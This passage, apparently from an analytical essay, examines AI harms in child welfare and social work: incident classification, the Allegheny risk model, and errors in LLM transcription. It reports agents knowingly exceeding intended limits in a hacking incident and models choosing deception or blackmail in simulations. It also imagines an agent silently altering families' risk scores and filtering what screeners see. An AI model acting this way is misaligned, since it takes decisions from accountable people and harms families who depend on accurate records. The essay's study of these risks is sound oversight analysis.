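| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4.4% |

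On these figures, 85 percent of the incidents had a main cause other than the model's behaviour. The share is 81 percent without the privacy failures, for which Jiao and colleagues hold developers and deployers jointly responsible.

The boundary between the groups is unclear. In a sample of 150 incidents, the researchers' agreement on the main failure before discussion was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. By convention, firm conclusions need more than 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. People might disagree about cases such as Snapchat's chatbot, which discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The study classes this as a deployment failure because of the setting, but one could as easily attribute it to the chatbot's behavior.

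The deployment group includes 398 incidents of this "contextual norm" type and another 146 in which a product encouraged children to rely on it too much or treat it as a person. If all 544 were attributed to the model, its share would rise from 15 to 56 percent. That is an extreme reading, since some of those cases surely do depend on the setting, but it shows how sensitive the headline figure is to the classification. At least one of the study's choices raises the model's share instead. The study attributes to the model an incident in which a school's weapon detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, although the student ended up in handcuffs because nobody checked the alert before armed police responded.

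Even when the main cause of an incident lay outside the model, a better model might still have helped. Sexualised depiction and sexual exploitation of children make up 447 of the incidents, a third of the total, and Narayanan and Kapoor single out sexual images of children as material that models should refuse to make. The sample also can't measure how much alignment has achieved, because harm that training has prevented never enters a database.

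News reports also favour events that are sudden, visible and shocking. None of the examples in the paper is a child protection scoring tool. This method would miss the kind of harm discussed in the earlier sections, because families cannot see their scores. The count is reasonable evidence that testing models is not enough to protect children from AI products, but it provides almost no information about how often risk scores do harm.

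### Where the analogy with AI agents breaks down

The Allegheny model has no goals and cannot judge its task. Someone who told a capable language model to find endangered children by predicting removals might get a useful objection, because the weaknesses of that proxy are in the published literature. Developers might also build such a system to flag cases where a high score rests on a teenager's probation record but the call is about a younger child's absences. Alignment in a strong sense, with the interests of the people affected, could then prevent some harms that a regression does not.

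However, noticing a problem does not ensure that an agent will act on it. Großmann quotes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Agents recognised that the attack was outside what their developers intended and carried on. One agent's stated reasons were that the task was otherwise impossible and that there were "peers doing it". By METR's account the agents were misaligned, and the presence of other agents seems to have made matters worse, so assigning the incident to only one kind of risk would be artificial.

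An agent may also score only one family at a time, in which case, like a screener, it could not see that one group's scores run high. To find that pattern, it would need access to thousands of files and to what happened afterwards in each case.

That access creates a different danger. Pierucci and colleagues cite simulations in which leading models of 2025 chose deception or blackmail when it helped with an assigned goal, even while acknowledging that it broke the rules. A regression cannot do this. An agency could reasonably guard against a misaligned agent by restricting the files it can read and the actions it can take, but this would make missing context harder to fix. Loosening those restrictions to supply the context would also be reasonable, but it would make misalignment harder to guard against.

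Human review has a similar problem. Allegheny's screeners could compensate for faulty scores because the files they checked did not depend on the model. If the same AI system summarized the file and recommended the decision, a mistake could appear in both and make the summary seem to confirm the recommendation. This could happen without any intent to mislead. Dobbe's pilots can cope with unreliable forecasts partly because the errors are not deliberately hidden from them, whereas an AI agent pursuing an aim of its own could choose what the screener saw.

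The case shows that alignment is not sufficient for safety. It is not evidence about whether alignment is necessary, because a regression cannot be misaligned in the way an agent can. For capable agents, alignment may well be necessary wherever people depend on the agent's own account of what it did. A child welfare agency could then need both a trustworthy agent and sound rules, and money spent on one would not make up for lacking the other.

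An agent that is willing to object also needs limits on how it acts on its objections. Suppose an agent thinks that old jail bookings count for too much and lowers the scores of families who have them without telling anyone. Those families may benefit, but nobody authorised the change, and another agent's unreported change could leave a child in danger. An agent that reports its objection to the county and leaves the score alone keeps the decision with people whom voters and courts can hold to account.

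### Language models in social work

Social workers already use general-purpose models, mainly for paperwork. These models appeal for much the same reason as risk scores do. Care records can span decades, which makes them too long to read in full, and workers have sometimes missed details that could have prevented harm, as *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* notes.

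In Britain, the most common use seems to be transcription, in which a tool records a conversation and drafts the case note. CARE (2026), a Christian charity, reports that 85 local authorities use such tools in social care, citing research by the Ada Lovelace Institute. The institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers in 17 authorities, along with senior staff who buy and evaluate the tools. Almost all of the social workers described benefits, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, written for the institute, Parker (2026) says that workers could spend considerably more time with the people in their care, provided that someone reviews the output properly.

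The same research found errors that matter, and CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. An invented warning is a component failure, but its later effects may resemble the record loop. A later worker who reads the warning in the file has no reason to doubt it, and may watch that family more closely and write more notes about it. Nobody appears to have followed such an error through to a later decision.

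Other parts of the Allegheny story recur even when no output is faulty. Government Technology reports that councils mostly evaluate the tools on efficiency rather than on their effect on the people receiving care. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*, the institute described councils' approach to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch". Social workers could face professional or legal consequences for mistakes in machine-drafted notes, according to the British Association of Social Workers' *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. A supervisor who approves a default is exposed in the same way.

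Reviewing the tool's output is the main safeguard, but it takes up some of the time the tool saves. In a design study with practitioners, *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), three workers said they could simply copy and paste the reports the tool wrote.

Some invented figures show how this can undo an improvement in the model. A council produces 50,000 notes a year, and 250 of the drafts contain a serious error. Workers who read carefully catch 90 percent of the errors, leaving 25 in the files. The council then buys a better model that makes half as many errors, 125. Because the drafts look so good, workers skim them and catch only half of the errors, leaving about 62 in the files, more than twice as many as before.

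Problems with the target recur too. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was keeping some families involved for too long. They asked a language model to read about 6,000 notes from 100 cases and mark those relevant to the activities in the family's written plan. They then compared its answers with their own. Among notes that the researchers judged irrelevant, the model wrongly marked 27 percent as relevant in short cases and 47 percent in long ones. (In the very longest cases the figure was 38 percent.)

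The model was Llama 3.1, from 2024, and today's models would probably make fewer such errors. Some errors arose because names had been removed to protect families, so the model could not tell which parent a note described. But a newer model would not by itself fix the deeper problem Moon and colleagues found, which is that in the longest cases a new crisis, such as a parent's drug use or arrest, often made the written plan obsolete. A tool that accurately tracked the plan would then report little progress while the caseworker was dealing with what mattered. Even the agency's own staff could disagree about what counted as progress, such as whether a caseworker who reluctantly mediated between separated parents had advanced a plan to find them a mediator.

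A general-purpose model has an advantage over a regression here, because an agency could set it to flag when the notes no longer fit the plan. The study did not test whether it would do so reliably.

Some faults do call for a different model. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes an experiment in which Rickman swapped the gendered words in 617 real adult long-term care records and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described the same facts more objectively for men, and recast them as emotional sensitivity and anxiety for women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap. An agency that found this bias could remove much of it by switching to Llama 3, which supports O'Keefe's point that some safety work belongs at the level of the model.

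Transcription would also let researchers test directly how much a better model achieves on its own, because they could compare the final notes with recordings of what people said. With families' consent, councils could randomly assign teams to receive a better model, protected time for checking notes, both, or neither. Researchers would then count the serious errors left in each group's notes. If the better model reduced errors only in teams with time to check, improving the model without changing the workload would be a poor use of money. Researchers would also need to follow a sample of the errors into later decisions, since a false warning that nobody reads does less harm than one that leads to an investigation.
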